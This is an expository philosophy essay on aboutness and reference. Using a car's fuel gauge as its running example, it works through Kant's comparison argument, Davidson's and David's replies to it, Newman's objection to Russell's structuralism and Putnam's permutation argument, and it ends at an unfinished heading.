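# Representation and its objects: whether aboutness needs a separate check on what a sign stands for

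## Signs, meanings and referents, and two questions about the link between them

Aboutness is the property of being directed at, or concerning, something. Maps, spoken words, thermometer readings and beliefs about the weather all have it, as do some patterns of brain activity, on most accounts in cognitive science. Philosophers also call it intentionality, a term that has little to do with intending to act. Modern discussion usually starts with Franz Brentano, the Austrian psychologist who in 1874 took "direction toward an object" to be the mark of the mental, as Martínez (2025) recounts in *Mental Representation*. Ludwig Wittgenstein later asked, "What makes my image of him into an image of him?", a question that *How To Get About* (2024) takes up.

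It is natural to picture signs on one side, things on the other, and aboutness as a link between them. Since links can fail, it seems someone ought to be able to check them, and a check seems to require independent access, a way of reaching the thing that does not go through the sign. Whether aboutness needs such a check is hard to discuss while the word "meaning" covers half a dozen different matters. The example of a car's fuel gauge is enough to distinguish most of them.

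### The gauge, the tank and the stuck needle

In a car's fuel gauge, a float in the tank rises and falls with the fuel, an electrical signal follows the float, and a needle on the dashboard moves. The *vehicle* is the physical thing that does the representing, here the position of the needle. The *referent* is the thing in the world that the needle's position stands for, the tank with its fuel. The *content* is what the representation presents, and it determines when the representation is correct. If the needle points to the half mark, the content is that the tank is half full. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, used the same instrument to distinguish the reference, "my gas tank", from the content, "half full", and also called them topic and comment.

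Topic and comment can vary separately. If the fuel gauges in two cars both read half, the comment is the same but the topics differ. If one gauge is replaced with a lamp that lights when fuel runs low, its topic stays the same but the comment becomes less detailed. Dretske took a similar case from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a photograph of a black horse, shot from far away in bad light and out of focus, shows only a blurry spot but is still a picture of that horse. Martínez notes that writers often use "content" as an umbrella term for anything a state represents, including its topic, such as the tank. Using the word only for the comment makes error easier to describe.

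If the needle sticks at half while the tank runs dry, it *misrepresents* the tank. Its position is still about this tank, and its content is still that the tank is half full, which is now false. Misrepresentation requires both the topic and the comment to stay the same. If the stuck needle were no longer about the tank, it would have nothing to be wrong about, and if its content had changed to "empty", it would be right. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, contrasts states that can misrepresent with things that have only what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, such as smoke or the rings in a tree trunk. A stuck needle has natural meaning too, because a mechanic can treat it as evidence of a fault, and as evidence of a fault it is not in error. Dretske allows for error by defining a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with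 something else, since a device can fail to perform its function.

A representation can have content but no referent. People have had beliefs about tree spirits, to use Martínez's example, and those beliefs have content even though tree spirits in all likelihood don't exist. This is another reason to distinguish content from referent.

The vehicle is easier to identify in the gauge than in a brain, because the gauge's designers decided that the angle of the needle would count and that its colour and temperature would not. Frances Egan holds that representational vehicles are real structures in the brain, while the contents that scientists assign to them are a practical gloss outside the theory proper. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, reply that experimenters find vehicles by assigning contents. They look for neural signals that correlate with some variable, such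 as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat the signal as representing that variable. They then revise both, sometimes moving from single cells to whole populations or from the rate of firing to its timing. If experimenters do work this way, they cannot always identify the vehicle first and interpret it afterwards.

### Saussure's pair and Peirce's three parts

Much writing on signs uses another pair of words, *signifier* and *signified*, which come from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. The signified is a concept, although readers often take it to be the thing a word stands for. In the *Course in General Linguistics*, which colleagues compiled from notes on his lectures and published in 1916, Saussure rejects the idea of a language as a list of names for things. He argues that a linguistic sign joins a concept (the signified) to a sound-image (the signifier), which is the psychological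 imprint of a sound, like those a person has in mind when reciting verse silently. Both halves are therefore mental, and he compares them to the front and back of a sheet of paper because nobody can cut one without cutting the other. The thing a word stands for, such as an ox in a field, is not part of the sign.

The half mark on a fuel gauge can be treated as a signifier whose signified is the concept *half full*. A driver can learn to connect the two from the handbook, without ever looking into a tank. The fuel itself is neither signifier nor signified. Agreement among drivers can link the mark to the concept, but it can't link the resulting sign to the fuel in the tank.

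Saussure had reasons for leaving the referent out of his account of signs. He argued that the bond between signifier and signified is arbitrary, since speakers call an ox *bœuf* on one side of a border and *Ochs* on the other. He also held that a sign's value depends on other signs. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can signify the same animal, but they differ in value because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat, while French uses *mouton* for both. Similarly, a fuel gauge needle halfway between "E" and "F" excludes less on a bare dial than on one with every eighth marked. The comparison is imperfect because a needle that climbs as the fuel rises has some natural bond with what it shows, and Saussure wanted signs in the strict sense to have none. On this account, relations among signs fix much of their meaning without reference to things, but how a speaker gets from the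 sign to the ox is left open.

In *Meaning, semantics and semiotics*, Burton-Roberts (2011) thinks Saussure's sheet of paper is the wrong image for the sign. The front and back of a sheet are symmetrical, but signifying runs one way, from signifier to signified. Burton-Roberts also holds, against Saussure, that a concept has to exist before anything can signify it. This criticism still treats the signified as a concept, so it does not bring the referent back into the account either.

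The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce did include it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, he divided signification into a sign, an object and an *interpretant*, which is roughly the understanding that the sign produces in whoever reads it. For the gauge, these are the needle's position, the fuel and the driver's thought that the tank is half full. For Peirce, a sign signifies only in being interpreted, so a needle that nobody could ever read would signify nothing. In his early work, he also treated each interpretant as a further sign of the same object, which needs its own interpretant, and he accepted the endless chain that follows. The encyclopedia entry describes Peirce's object as whatever is "signified", which conflicts with Saussure's use of the word and probably helps the common mistake persist.

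### Which representationalism

One can accept these distinctions without accepting *representationalism*, which, in the sense that goes with the picture of two realms, is the view that theorists should explain thought and language by a relation of standing for things separate from them. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, describes the two best-known pragmatist attacks on this view. Richard Rorty rejected the idea that mind or language mirrors nature. Huw Price has a narrower target, the idea that truth and reference are substantial, explanatory relations between words or thoughts and things in the world. A critic of this kind can agree that the sentence "the tank is half full" is about the tank and is false when the tank is dry, but denies that a special relation between the word "tank" and the tank explains how people use the sentence.

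Two other doctrines share the name. Representationalism about consciousness is the view that what an experience is like for the person having it consists in, or depends on, what the experience represents. Macpherson (2014), in *Is the Sense-Data Theory a Representationalist Theory?*, sorts the many versions of this view. Some philosophers also apply the label to indirect realism, the theory that people directly perceive only inner items called sense-data and perceive the world through them, though Macpherson reports disagreement about whether the label fits. Someone can accept or reject either doctrine without taking a side on whether reference explains language.

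### What makes the link, and how anyone could find out

The *constitutive question* is what makes a representation about one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* separates it from the question of what a given symbol means, since someone can know what a word means to a group of people without knowing which facts about them give it that meaning. Resemblance does not answer the constitutive question. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of a photograph of Judy, which looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy but is still a photograph of Judy. Similarly, a fuel gauge needle at half matches every half-full tank in the car park. Something else determines which tank it represents, perhaps the wiring, the manufacturer's design or the driver's habit of relying on it.

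Martínez divides the constitutive question further, into what makes something a representation at all (why the needle's angle is one and its colour is not) and what gives it its content. The answer may differ between kinds of representation. *How To Get About* argues that words and thoughts are about things in different ways, and that attempts to explain aboutness have long failed because they assumed a single account must cover both.

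The *checking question* is how anyone, or the system itself, could find out. A person can check what a sign is about or whether it is correct, and the two are easy to confuse. A mechanic can trace the wire or read the manual to learn what the gauge is about, but has to put a dipstick in the tank to learn whether its reading is correct.

Neither check can replace the other. A passage from Dretske in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describes an observer who wants to know how a pressure gauge represents a tank. The observer needs to know what pressure would put the gauge in its current state if it were working properly. If that pressure is 10 psi, the gauge represents the tank as being at 10 psi, and the observer can establish this without measuring the tank's pressure. The reverse case is a truck with two half-full fuel tanks and one gauge, which reads half. A driver who checks both tanks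 with a dipstick can confirm that the reading is correct without knowing which tank it is about.

Neither check answers the constitutive question. Drivers know that the gauge is about the fuel without having an agreed theory of why. Conversely, the connection to one of the truck's tanks might settle what the needle is about even if the wire ran through a sealed panel that nobody could open. Many philosophers think minds are like this. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) attributes to Jerry Fodor, John Searle, Dretske and others the belief that there is always a fact about what a person's mental state means, whether or not any observer could discover it. Dennett rejects that belief. The constitutive and checking questions are therefore distinct, but showing that their answers are independent takes further argument, and some of the competing theories deny that they are.

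Checking may also be harder in general than the gauge example suggests. The driver can compare the gauge with a dipstick, but must see and interpret the dipstick's reading too. This raises Immanuel Kant's worry that people can only ever compare one representation with another.

### Borrowed aboutness

Lessons about minds drawn from a dashboard gauge are open to doubt, because the gauge arguably gets its aboutness from the people who make and use it. Dennett gives the example of an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only insofar as people designed it for their use. If the same text were put into a computer that answered typed questions, a naive user might suppose there was someone to talk to, but the system would still be a tool whose meaning depended on people. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality and contrast it with the *original* intentionality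 that minds supposedly have on their own.

Moving the gauge shows the difference. If someone takes it out of the car and fits it to a boat's water tank, the same needle position now means half a tank of water, because people use the gauge for something else, though nothing inside it has changed. (Dennett's example is a coin detector shipped from the United States to Panama.) Dretske wrote in 1984 that a gauge's construction and the laws governing it clearly reveal what it indicates, and that seems right for the workings of the float and the needle. But whether a stuck needle counts as an error depends on the gauge's purpose, which comes from its makers and users.

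If minds have original aboutness, something other than a user has to supply it, which makes the constitutive question much harder to answer for a belief than for a gauge. Dennett denies that original aboutness exists, and counts Ruth Millikan, Donald Davidson, Rorty and W. V. Quine on his side. He also says the case for an absolute divide between people and artifacts is a persuasive theme but "not really an argument".

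Philosophers and cognitive scientists have responded to the apparent need for a check in several ways. Some ground aboutness in causes, functions or shared structure, which can hold whether or not anyone verifies them. Mark Bickhard treats representation as a system's anticipation of how its own interactions will go, so the system can detect an error when the anticipation fails. Interpretivists hold that having a state with a given content consists in being interpretable, by the right standards, as having it. Price and Rorty explain language by what people do with it, without appealing to a relation of representation. Others try to explain thought and behaviour without inner representations, which would leave no inner sign whose link to the world needed checking.

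## The argument that a representation cannot be compared with its object

Kant's worry appears in the *Jäsche Logic* (1800), a handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled on Kant's behalf. The handbook starts from the traditional definition of truth as the agreement of a cognition with its object. A cognition here is a judgment, which can be true or false. To find out whether the two agree, a person would have to compare them, but "I can compare the object with my cognition, however, only by cognizing it." A person can therefore judge only whether one cognition of the object agrees with another. On this view, the driver who checks the fuel gauge with a dipstick has compared two representations of the fuel with each other, but has not compared either of them with the fuel itself.

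Philosophers call this the comparison argument, and it is much older than Kant. Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, lists the ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus among those who advanced it, along with Gottlob Frege, John Dewey, Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson. The *Jäsche Logic* illustrates it with a court case. A man makes a statement and calls a witness whom nobody there knows. To establish his own credibility, the witness insists that the man who called him is honest. The statement now depends on the witness's word, which depends on the man's honesty, so the court has learned nothing. The ancients called this kind of circle a *diallelus*. Kant's most likely source was an entry on that term in Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*, which uses the same example.

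### The five steps

Vanzo reconstructs the argument as three premises and two conclusions:

1. Truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object.
2. To establish whether a cognition agrees with its object, one must compare the two.
3. It is impossible to compare cognitions with their objects.
4. So it is impossible to establish which cognitions agree with their objects.
5. So it is impossible to establish which cognitions are true.

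Vanzo adds the premise that comparison is needed, which is not explicit in the handbook, because the conclusion would not follow without it. The handbook's reason why comparison is impossible is that the object is "outside me" and the cognition is in me, but as Vanzo remarks, this is not very enlightening. The court scene gives a better reason. To check a judgment about an object, a person consults other judgments about it, and these are like the unknown witness. Their agreement with the original judgment gives it no support unless there is more reason to believe them than to believe the original.

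For Kant, the senses cannot break the circle, because a person learns about a particular object from sensory input only once the mind has combined that input with concepts in a judgment, and such judgments can be wrong, as they are in dreams and illusions. He also did not think that a large body of judgments could be trusted just because it was coherent. He regarded the philosophy of Christian Wolff, a German rationalist of the previous generation, as a model of systematic order, but thought it contained false principles and fallacious proofs. The argument covers only judgments that depend on experience, such as "the tank is half full". By contrast, analyzing the word "human" is enough to establish that all humans are animals, without inspecting any humans.

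### Scepticism, idealism and the case against correspondence

Sextus accepted the premises and the conclusion, and held that people cannot tell true judgments from false ones. Most later philosophers who used the argument found that unacceptable and looked for a premise to reject.

George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish idealist, blamed the problem of comparing ideas with objects on the assumption that objects exist independently of minds. He held that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", so if ideas had to match something of a different kind, nobody could establish the match. If the things people perceive are in some sense products of the mind, people can know them without comparing their ideas with anything outside it.

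On Vanzo's reading, Kant also drew an idealist conclusion. "Outside me" can mean either in space or independent of any mind, and Kant thought that objects in space are outside us only in the first sense. The argument that we cannot compare a representation with its object works only if objects are "things in themselves", Kant's term for mind-independent things, and he denied that objects in space are. Perceptual judgments could still be false, so he needed a test to sort the true ones from the false. A judgment passes if it arises from the senses, fits the general laws that structure all experience, and describes an event that is causally connected to the events described by other such judgments. A judgment based on a dream of filling the tank fails, because the rest of experience contains no trip to the petrol station and no petrol.

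Kant's test compares judgments with other judgments, which the comparison argument was supposed to have shown is useless. If comparing judgments with each other amounts to comparing them with the object when the object is mind-dependent, a realist can ask why it does not when the object is mind-independent. Kant's answer depends on a further doctrine, that the senses reveal only how things relate to human faculties and never what things are like in themselves. The comparison argument alone gives someone who rejects that doctrine no reason to accept idealism.

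Vanzo counts at least eleven sentences from 1781 onwards in which Kant affirms the definition of truth as agreement, though many scholars have read him as giving it up. Sher, in *Lessons on Truth from Kant*, points to a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in which Kant answers the question of what truth is with this definition, but calls it absurd to ask for a general and certain criterion for recognising any truth whatever. He compares people who ask for such a criterion, and those who try to supply it, to one man milking a he-goat while another holds a sieve underneath. If Kant was right, the lack of a universal test is no objection to the definition.

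According to Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, Putnam argued in 1981 that it makes no sense to compare a whole system of beliefs with "unconceptualized reality" to see whether they match. Truth as correspondence with mind-independent facts would require a "God's Eye point of view", and there are only the points of view of actual people. Putnam proposed instead that truth is an idealisation of rational acceptability, so that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for inquiry. He did not equate truth with being justified now, because a statement can lose its justification but not its truth. On this view, experience still constrains belief, although concepts partly shape what people experience. Putnam abandoned this position, which he called internal realism, in the early 1990s.

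### Neurath, Schlick and the cathedral

In the 1930s the comparison argument divided the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to base all knowledge of the world on observation. They agreed that scientific theories are tested against "protocol sentences", which record observations, but disagreed about what protocol sentences are tested against. Otto Neurath argued in 1931 that nobody can compare a sentence with an observer's experiences, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Protocol Sentences*. His reason, according to Lauener's *Neurath's Protocol Sentences and Schlick's "Konstatierungen" versus Quine's Observation Sentences* (1982), was that testing a sentence means checking whether it is consistent with what one already accepts, and consistency is a relation between sentences. An experience is not a sentence, so it can be neither consistent nor inconsistent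 with one. On his view, when a new statement conflicts with the accepted system, scientists can discard the statement or revise the system, and they may have to discard even a protocol sentence.

Moritz Schlick, the Circle's founder, thought this argument absurd. *Hidden Agendas: Knowledge and Verification* describes his example, a sentence in his Baedeker travel guide about the number of spires on a certain cathedral. He could compare the sentence with the cathedral by going there and looking. Neurath, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel supposedly detected a "detestable metaphysics" in this, and Schlick accused them of relativism in return. He had a serious point, because one consistent set of sentences can include the claim that the cathedral has two spires while another includes its denial. Adding more sentences to each set won't show which of them describes the actual building.

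Hempel later suggested that the two sides had been discussing different questions. One is how far a given set of sentences, whatever its origin, supports a hypothesis, which depends only on relations among sentences. The other is which sentences to accept in the first place, which involves observation. The distinction is useful, but Davidson points out in *Empirical Content* that it left real disagreements unresolved. Schlick believed, and Neurath denied, that observation could establish some sentences once and for all and that comparing a sentence with reality was intelligible.

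Davidson sided mostly with Neurath. Scientists may say that a black raven confirms the law that all ravens are black, but the bird's existence gives nobody a reason to believe anything. A person has evidence for the law only on coming to believe that here is a black raven, and that belief is the evidence. But Davidson allowed that, in an ordinary sense, people carry out experiments and discover that some of their beliefs are false. Schlick's trip to the cathedral is an example. Neurath was right that looking at a building is not a check for logical consistency, but looking may still bear on whether the sentence is true. Schlick looks, the spires cause him to believe that there are two, and that belief either agrees with the guidebook or doesn't. He can correct the guidebook this way even though looking can sometimes mislead him.

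### Davidson on confrontation

In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Davidson argued that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief." He called a confrontation between belief and reality absurd, since nobody can "get outside our skins" to find out what causes the events within. Other philosophers had tried to connect beliefs to reality through sensations, but Davidson argued that sensations cannot justify beliefs. A sensation of a flashing green light causes the belief that a green light is flashing without justifying it. If sensations do carry information, that information may be false, and nobody can guarantee that it is true. Davidson therefore accepted causal intermediaries between beliefs and the world, such as light and nerves, but rejected intermediaries that were supposed to serve as evidence.

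The step from causes to reasons can be challenged, because a sensation that causes a belief might also support it in some other way. Davidson thought that support had to be a logical relation, so only something with propositional content could support a belief. Philosophers who think that experiences present the world as being a certain way can reject this view.

Under the slogan "correspondence without confrontation", Davidson argued that a person's beliefs must be mostly true, because in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. Any one belief may still be false, but a belief that fits with most of the others has a presumption in its favour. Unlike Sextus, Davidson did not conclude that people cannot know which beliefs are true, and unlike Putnam he did not redefine truth.

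In *Afterthoughts*, which he added a few years later, Davidson no longer wanted to call his view either a correspondence theory or a coherence theory, since he thought nobody had explained what correspondence could consist in. He also gave up the usual complaint that correspondence theories must be wrong because nobody could tell whether a belief corresponds to reality. He wrote that it depends on the false assumption that truth is "transparently epistemic", that is, a matter of what people can find out. He still held that all evidence for a belief must come from other beliefs. So one can accept Davidson's claim about evidence and reject the comparison argument as an argument about the nature of truth.

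### Whether knowing requires comparing

In *Anti-Realism*, David (2016) gives the most detailed criticism of the argument, and it centers on the same distinction between what truth is and how people find it. Opponents of correspondence reason that if truth is agreement with reality, then anyone who knows something must know that their belief agrees with reality, and must have compared the two to know this. David finds a mistake in each of these steps.

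Knowledge requires a true belief, but the believer need not know that the belief is true. Small children and some animals know things without thinking about whether their beliefs are true. Adults seldom think about this either. Someone who sees that a shirt is grey does not reason from the premise "my belief that the shirt is grey is true".

Even if truth is correspondence, it does not follow that a person who knows a belief is true also knows that it corresponds to reality. Water is H₂O, but people knew they were drinking water long before anyone knew they were drinking H₂O. A definition of water need not provide a way to recognise it, and the same is true of a definition of truth. Anyone who insists that a good definition must provide a test is assuming the kind of anti-realism that the argument was meant to establish.

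Finally, a person can learn that a belief corresponds to reality without comparing the two. A driver who finds out that the tank is half full can notice that she believes this and infer that her belief is true. If she also accepts the correspondence theory, she can infer that her belief corresponds to reality. She relies on her knowledge of the tank and never inspects the belief and the tank side by side. Perception normally forms new beliefs, so there is no earlier belief to compare with reality. People do sometimes check beliefs they already hold, as the driver with the dipstick does, but David thinks the comparison argument treats this special case as the model for all knowledge.

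David's reply shows that correspondence does not add a new obstacle to knowledge, but it does not show that people have knowledge. A sceptic will still ask how the driver knew about the tank in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* observes that the rivals of correspondence may be no better placed. Finding out whether one belief coheres with all of a person's other beliefs seems at least as hard as finding out whether it matches a fact.

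William Alston, Wolfgang Künne and Douglas McDermid have also criticised the use of the comparison argument against correspondence. Künne, as quoted in Fiedler's *In defence of a correspondence theory of truth*, holds that a proposition is true if and only if things really are as they are according to it. On Alston's account, the proposition that the tank is half full is true if and only if the tank is half full. Neither account includes a method for finding out whether a proposition is true, so the lack of one cannot refute it. Vanzo reports that McDermid uses a modified version of the argument to conclude only that understanding truth as correspondence does not give inquirers any rules of action. That seems right, though a definition can be correct without being useful as advice. An instruction to believe only what corresponds to the facts, for example, does not help a driver choose between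 a gauge and a dipstick.

### Whether comparing requires bare access

Whether comparison is impossible depends on what "compare" means. Vanzo takes comparing a judgment with its object to mean checking whether some reliable information about the object supports the judgment. A driver does this when checking the oil level with a dipstick. Comparison in this sense is impossible only if no information about the world is reliable, which amounts to scepticism about the senses. In a stricter sense, comparing would mean setting the judgment beside the object without using any further representation of the object. That may well be impossible, but it is not evident why anyone would need to do it. The argument seems strong as long as readers take "compare" strictly in the claim that comparison is impossible and loosely in the claim that it is necessary.

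David finds that the strict version would also rule out comparing two cognitions. If people can compare only their cognitions of things, and never the things themselves, then comparing two cognitions would take cognitions of those cognitions, and so on without end. Defenders of the argument therefore have to exempt cognitions from the rule. They can fall back on the claim that a person can compare a judgment with an object only by means of a further cognition of the object. David is willing to grant this, but it does not follow that the person has merely compared two cognitions, just as needing scales to weigh a parcel does not mean that a person weighs something other than the parcel.

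To check a fuel gauge, a driver needs access to the fuel that doesn't depend on the gauge. The argument that a representation cannot be compared with its object is persuasive because it confuses this requirement with a much stronger one, access that doesn't depend on any representation. A dipstick meets the weaker requirement, even though it is fallible and the driver has to read it. It is useful because it goes wrong for different reasons than the gauge does. A jammed float doesn't move the wet mark on the stick, so if the gauge and the stick agree, either both are roughly right or two unrelated faults happen to have produced the same reading. A second needle wired to the same float would always agree with the first, so it would be almost useless as a check.

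The witness in court has the same problem. He is no use because nobody knows him and his credibility comes entirely from the man he is vouching for. But two unknown witnesses who have never met can support each other by describing the same unusual detail, provided that each is at least somewhat more likely to mention it if it happened than if it didn't. Wolff's propositions were not independent in this way, because he derived them from one another, so their agreement was weak evidence for any of them.

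A determined sceptic will question the proviso that agreement between sources counts as evidence only if each source responds to the facts at least a little. Any evidence that they do respond comes from further sources. People can check each source in turn by relying on others, but they cannot check all of them at once, because every check relies on some source. The reply from second sources therefore explains how someone can correct a gauge, a guidebook or a perception, but it does not answer the doubt about all sources together. Investigators can still make progress without an accepted standard to start from, as the makers of early thermometers did.

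### From truth to aboutness

The comparison argument concerns whether a representation is true. Kant's account of falsehood shows that this question presupposes a particular object to which the representation relates. *A Correspondence Theory of Objects?* (Vanzo 2008) quotes a passage in which Kant writes that a cognition is false if it does not agree with the particular object it relates to, even when part of it would hold of something else. Suppose a fuel gauge reads half while its own tank is empty and the next car's tank is half full. The reading is false even though it matches the next car's tank.

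So one relation settles which object a judgment is about, and another holds if the judgment is true of that object. Plato already needed both to answer some opponents who argued that false judgment is impossible, because to judge falsely is to judge what is not, and what is not isn't there to be judged. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his solution was that in the sentence "Theaetetus sits", the name picks out Theaetetus and the verb ascribes a state to him. If he is in some other state, the sentence is false but still about him.

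Anyone who asks whether a thought is true must already know what the thought is about, or there would be nothing to compare it with. Even Sextus's conclusion that nobody can tell which judgments are true depends on judgments being about something, because a judgment that may be false must have something it could be false of. The comparison argument therefore cannot by itself show that thoughts fail to be about things.

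A parallel argument can be made about aboutness. To establish that a thought is about the tank, a person would have to examine the thought, the tank and the connection between them, but they can examine the tank only by thinking about it. David's distinction between a definition and a procedure also answers this version, because whatever makes a thought be about the tank could do so without anyone having verified it. The driver's inference about her own belief has a counterpart too. A person who has just thought about the tank can correctly conclude, "that thought was about the tank". But they pick out the tank by using the same ability to think of it, so the conclusion doesn't explain what that ability consists in.

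The reply from second sources does not carry over so well. A dipstick can test a gauge only if both are about the same tank. In the truck with two half-full tanks, the stick may agree with the gauge even though it is in the other tank, so agreement does not show that the two readings are about the same thing. A mechanic could find out which tank drives the needle by draining one and watching whether the needle drops, but would be relying on thoughts and words that are already about one tank or the other. That is not a problem when only the gauge is in question, but when thought and language as a whole are in question, there are no other representations with settled objects to rely on.

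The correspondence theory does not fill this gap. It explains the truth of a sentence partly by what its words stand for, so according to the encyclopedia, its success depends on that of the general theory of reference and intentionality. Davidson proposed that causes fix the object of a belief from the start, so nobody first identifies a belief and then looks for the thing it matches. In *The Emergence of Thought* he concedes that causes alone do not settle which object a belief is about, because a belief has many causes, some at the surface of the skin and some far beyond it. He thought the relevant cause was the one that two creatures both respond to while also responding to each other. If that is right, aboutness depends on a pattern of interaction and does not require anyone to compare a thought with its object. A complete list of true sentences could not replace that pattern if, as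 Putnam argued, one could change what all the words stand for and leave every sentence true.

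## Why a mapping between signs and things does not fix what the signs are about

If one street lies between two others, its line on a street plan lies between their lines. The plan has a *structural correspondence* to the town, which means that its signs can be assigned to things in the town so that relations among the signs mirror relations among the things. The same plan also corresponds in this way to countless other collections of things, most of which are not towns, so the correspondence alone does not fix what the plan is about. It seems promising as an answer to the constitutive question because a plan can match a town whether or not anyone has compared the two.

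### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people know events in the external world only through the perceptions those events cause. He assumed a roughly one-to-one match between causes and effects, so that relations among perceptions mirror relations among the events that cause them. This match would let people infer the structure of the physical world, but nothing about its intrinsic character. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in 1928, and *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003) presents his reply as a dilemma on which Russell's claim is either trivial or false.

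Newman's own illustration was a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of people who are acquainted. Suppose Ann knows Ben and Ben knows Cleo, but Ann and Cleo have never met. The map has three dots, *a*, *b* and *c*, with one line from *a* to *b* and another from *b* to *c*. The relation *joined by a line* has the same structure among the dots as the relation *acquainted* has among the people.

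The drawing matches a shoe, a candle and the Moon as perfectly as it matches the three people. If we pair *a* with the shoe, *b* with the candle and *c* with the Moon, we can define a relation R that holds between the shoe and the candle, between the candle and the Moon, and between nothing else. Two dots then have a line between them exactly when their partners stand in R. Each of the six ways to pair the dots with the objects yields a relation that fits the drawing, although the six pairings yield only three distinct relations, depending on which object is in the middle. The match can fail only if there are fewer than three objects.

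The same recipe works for any signs, with any relations among them, and any collection of things with at least as many members as there are signs. Some pairing *r* sends different signs to different things. For each relation R among the signs, we can define a relation R′ among the things that holds between *r(x)* and *r(y)* exactly when R holds between *x* and *y*. The new relations mirror the old ones by definition. Newman concluded that if people know only that some relation among physical events has a certain structure, they know hardly anything about those events except how many there are.

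*Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* restates this as a warning about definitions. If a mathematical model counts as representing the world whenever some relations among things in the world match it, then a model represents the world if and only if the world contains at least as many things as the model does. The logician Roy Cook remarked that this would reduce physics to "counting".

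One could object that R is not a real relation. Newman called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the objects it does hold between. But someone who knows only the structure of a relation cannot tell whether it is fictitious, even if they also know what the objects are. If the objects are Ann, Ben and Cleo, the claim that some relation among them forms a chain leaves open whether that relation is acquaintance, and who is in the middle. Newman thought that an important statement about structure has to concern a specified relation. For example, "the marks on this gauge follow the order of *more fuel*" could easily be false, since a mechanic might have wired the gauge backwards. But specifying a relation takes more than knowledge of structure, so Russell's claim is either trivial or false. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he had been wrong to say that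 only structure can be known.

Votsis replies that a claim can be informative even if someone could have derived it without observing anything. Arithmetic alone shows that 133 and 123 make 256, but a person who counts two piles and gets 256 still learns something about the piles. Similarly, scientists infer a structure from what they observe, then hold that one of the many concrete systems with that structure is the one they are investigating. This may rescue a kind of structural knowledge, but it doesn't explain aboutness, because it presupposes that the scientists' thoughts are already about one system and not the others.

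*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists as a common confusion the idea that Newman reduced a theory's "Ramsey sentence" to a claim about number. A Ramsey sentence replaces a theory's new terms with "there are some properties such that" and leaves the older vocabulary alone. Van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), gives the example of a small theory on which water consists of hydrogen atoms and oxygen atoms. Its Ramsey sentence is that there are three properties such that water is composed of things with the first and third and things with the second and third. This is still a claim about water, because "water" has kept its meaning. The content reduces to a claim about number only when no word keeps its meaning. Lutz, in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (2017), similarly distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, structural knowledge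 is trivial. On the other, it is substantial knowledge of how objects are related but does not include which objects they are, so structure does not settle what a sign stands for on either reading.

### Shuffling the referents

Whereas Newman started with a structure and looked for things to fit it, Hilary Putnam took a language whose words already have referents and exchanged those referents. According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, the easiest version of his argument needs only a *permutation*, a rearrangement that sends each object in the world to exactly one object and leaves none out.

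Consider a world with three objects: a cat called Nana, a mat and a cherry. Nana is on the mat, and nothing else is on anything. Let the permutation send the cat to the cherry, the mat to the cat and the cherry to the mat. Then reinterpret every expression by applying the permutation to whatever it used to stand for:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | the cat | the cherry |
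| "is a cat" | true of the cat | true of the cherry |
| "is a mat" | true of the mat | true of the cat |
| "is a cherry" | true of the cherry | true of the mat |
| "is on" | true of the cat and the mat, in that order | true of the cherry and the cat, in that order |

"Nana is a cat" is true on both the usual interpretation and the shuffled one, where "Nana" stands for the cherry and "is a cat" is true of the cherry. "Nana is on a mat" also stays true, because "is a mat" now applies to the cat, and "is on" is now true of the cherry and the cat, in that order. "A cherry is on a mat" stays false, because "is a cherry" now applies to the mat, and "is on" is not true of the mat and the cat in that order.

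The same holds for every other sentence in this language. A simple sentence such as "Nana is a cat" is true if the referent of the name is among the things the predicate applies to, and the permutation moves both together, so the sentence keeps its truth value. If two sentences keep their truth values, so do their negations and any combination of them with "and" or "or". Sentences with "everything" or "something" also keep theirs, because the permutation reaches every object and those words still range over the same three. No list of true sentences, however long, could distinguish the two interpretations. There are six permutations of three objects and 3,628,800 of ten.

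On the shuffled interpretation, "on" stands for a different relation from its usual one, and this relation happens to hold from the cherry to the cat. It may well be a fictitious relation in Newman's sense. The fact that the cherry is not on the cat in the usual sense of "on" is therefore no objection to the interpretation.

Another objection is that sentences have to be true or false in the right circumstances, including circumstances that never arise. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam extended the argument to answer this objection. Suppose that in any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" stands for cherries and "mat" for trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words stand for cats and mats. In all remaining situations, they stand for cherries and quarks. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the situations where a cat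 is on a mat, since no cherry is ever on a quark. So even if a speaker is right about whether the whole sentence is true in each possible situation, that does not determine what "cat" refers to.

### An ideal theory that cannot be false

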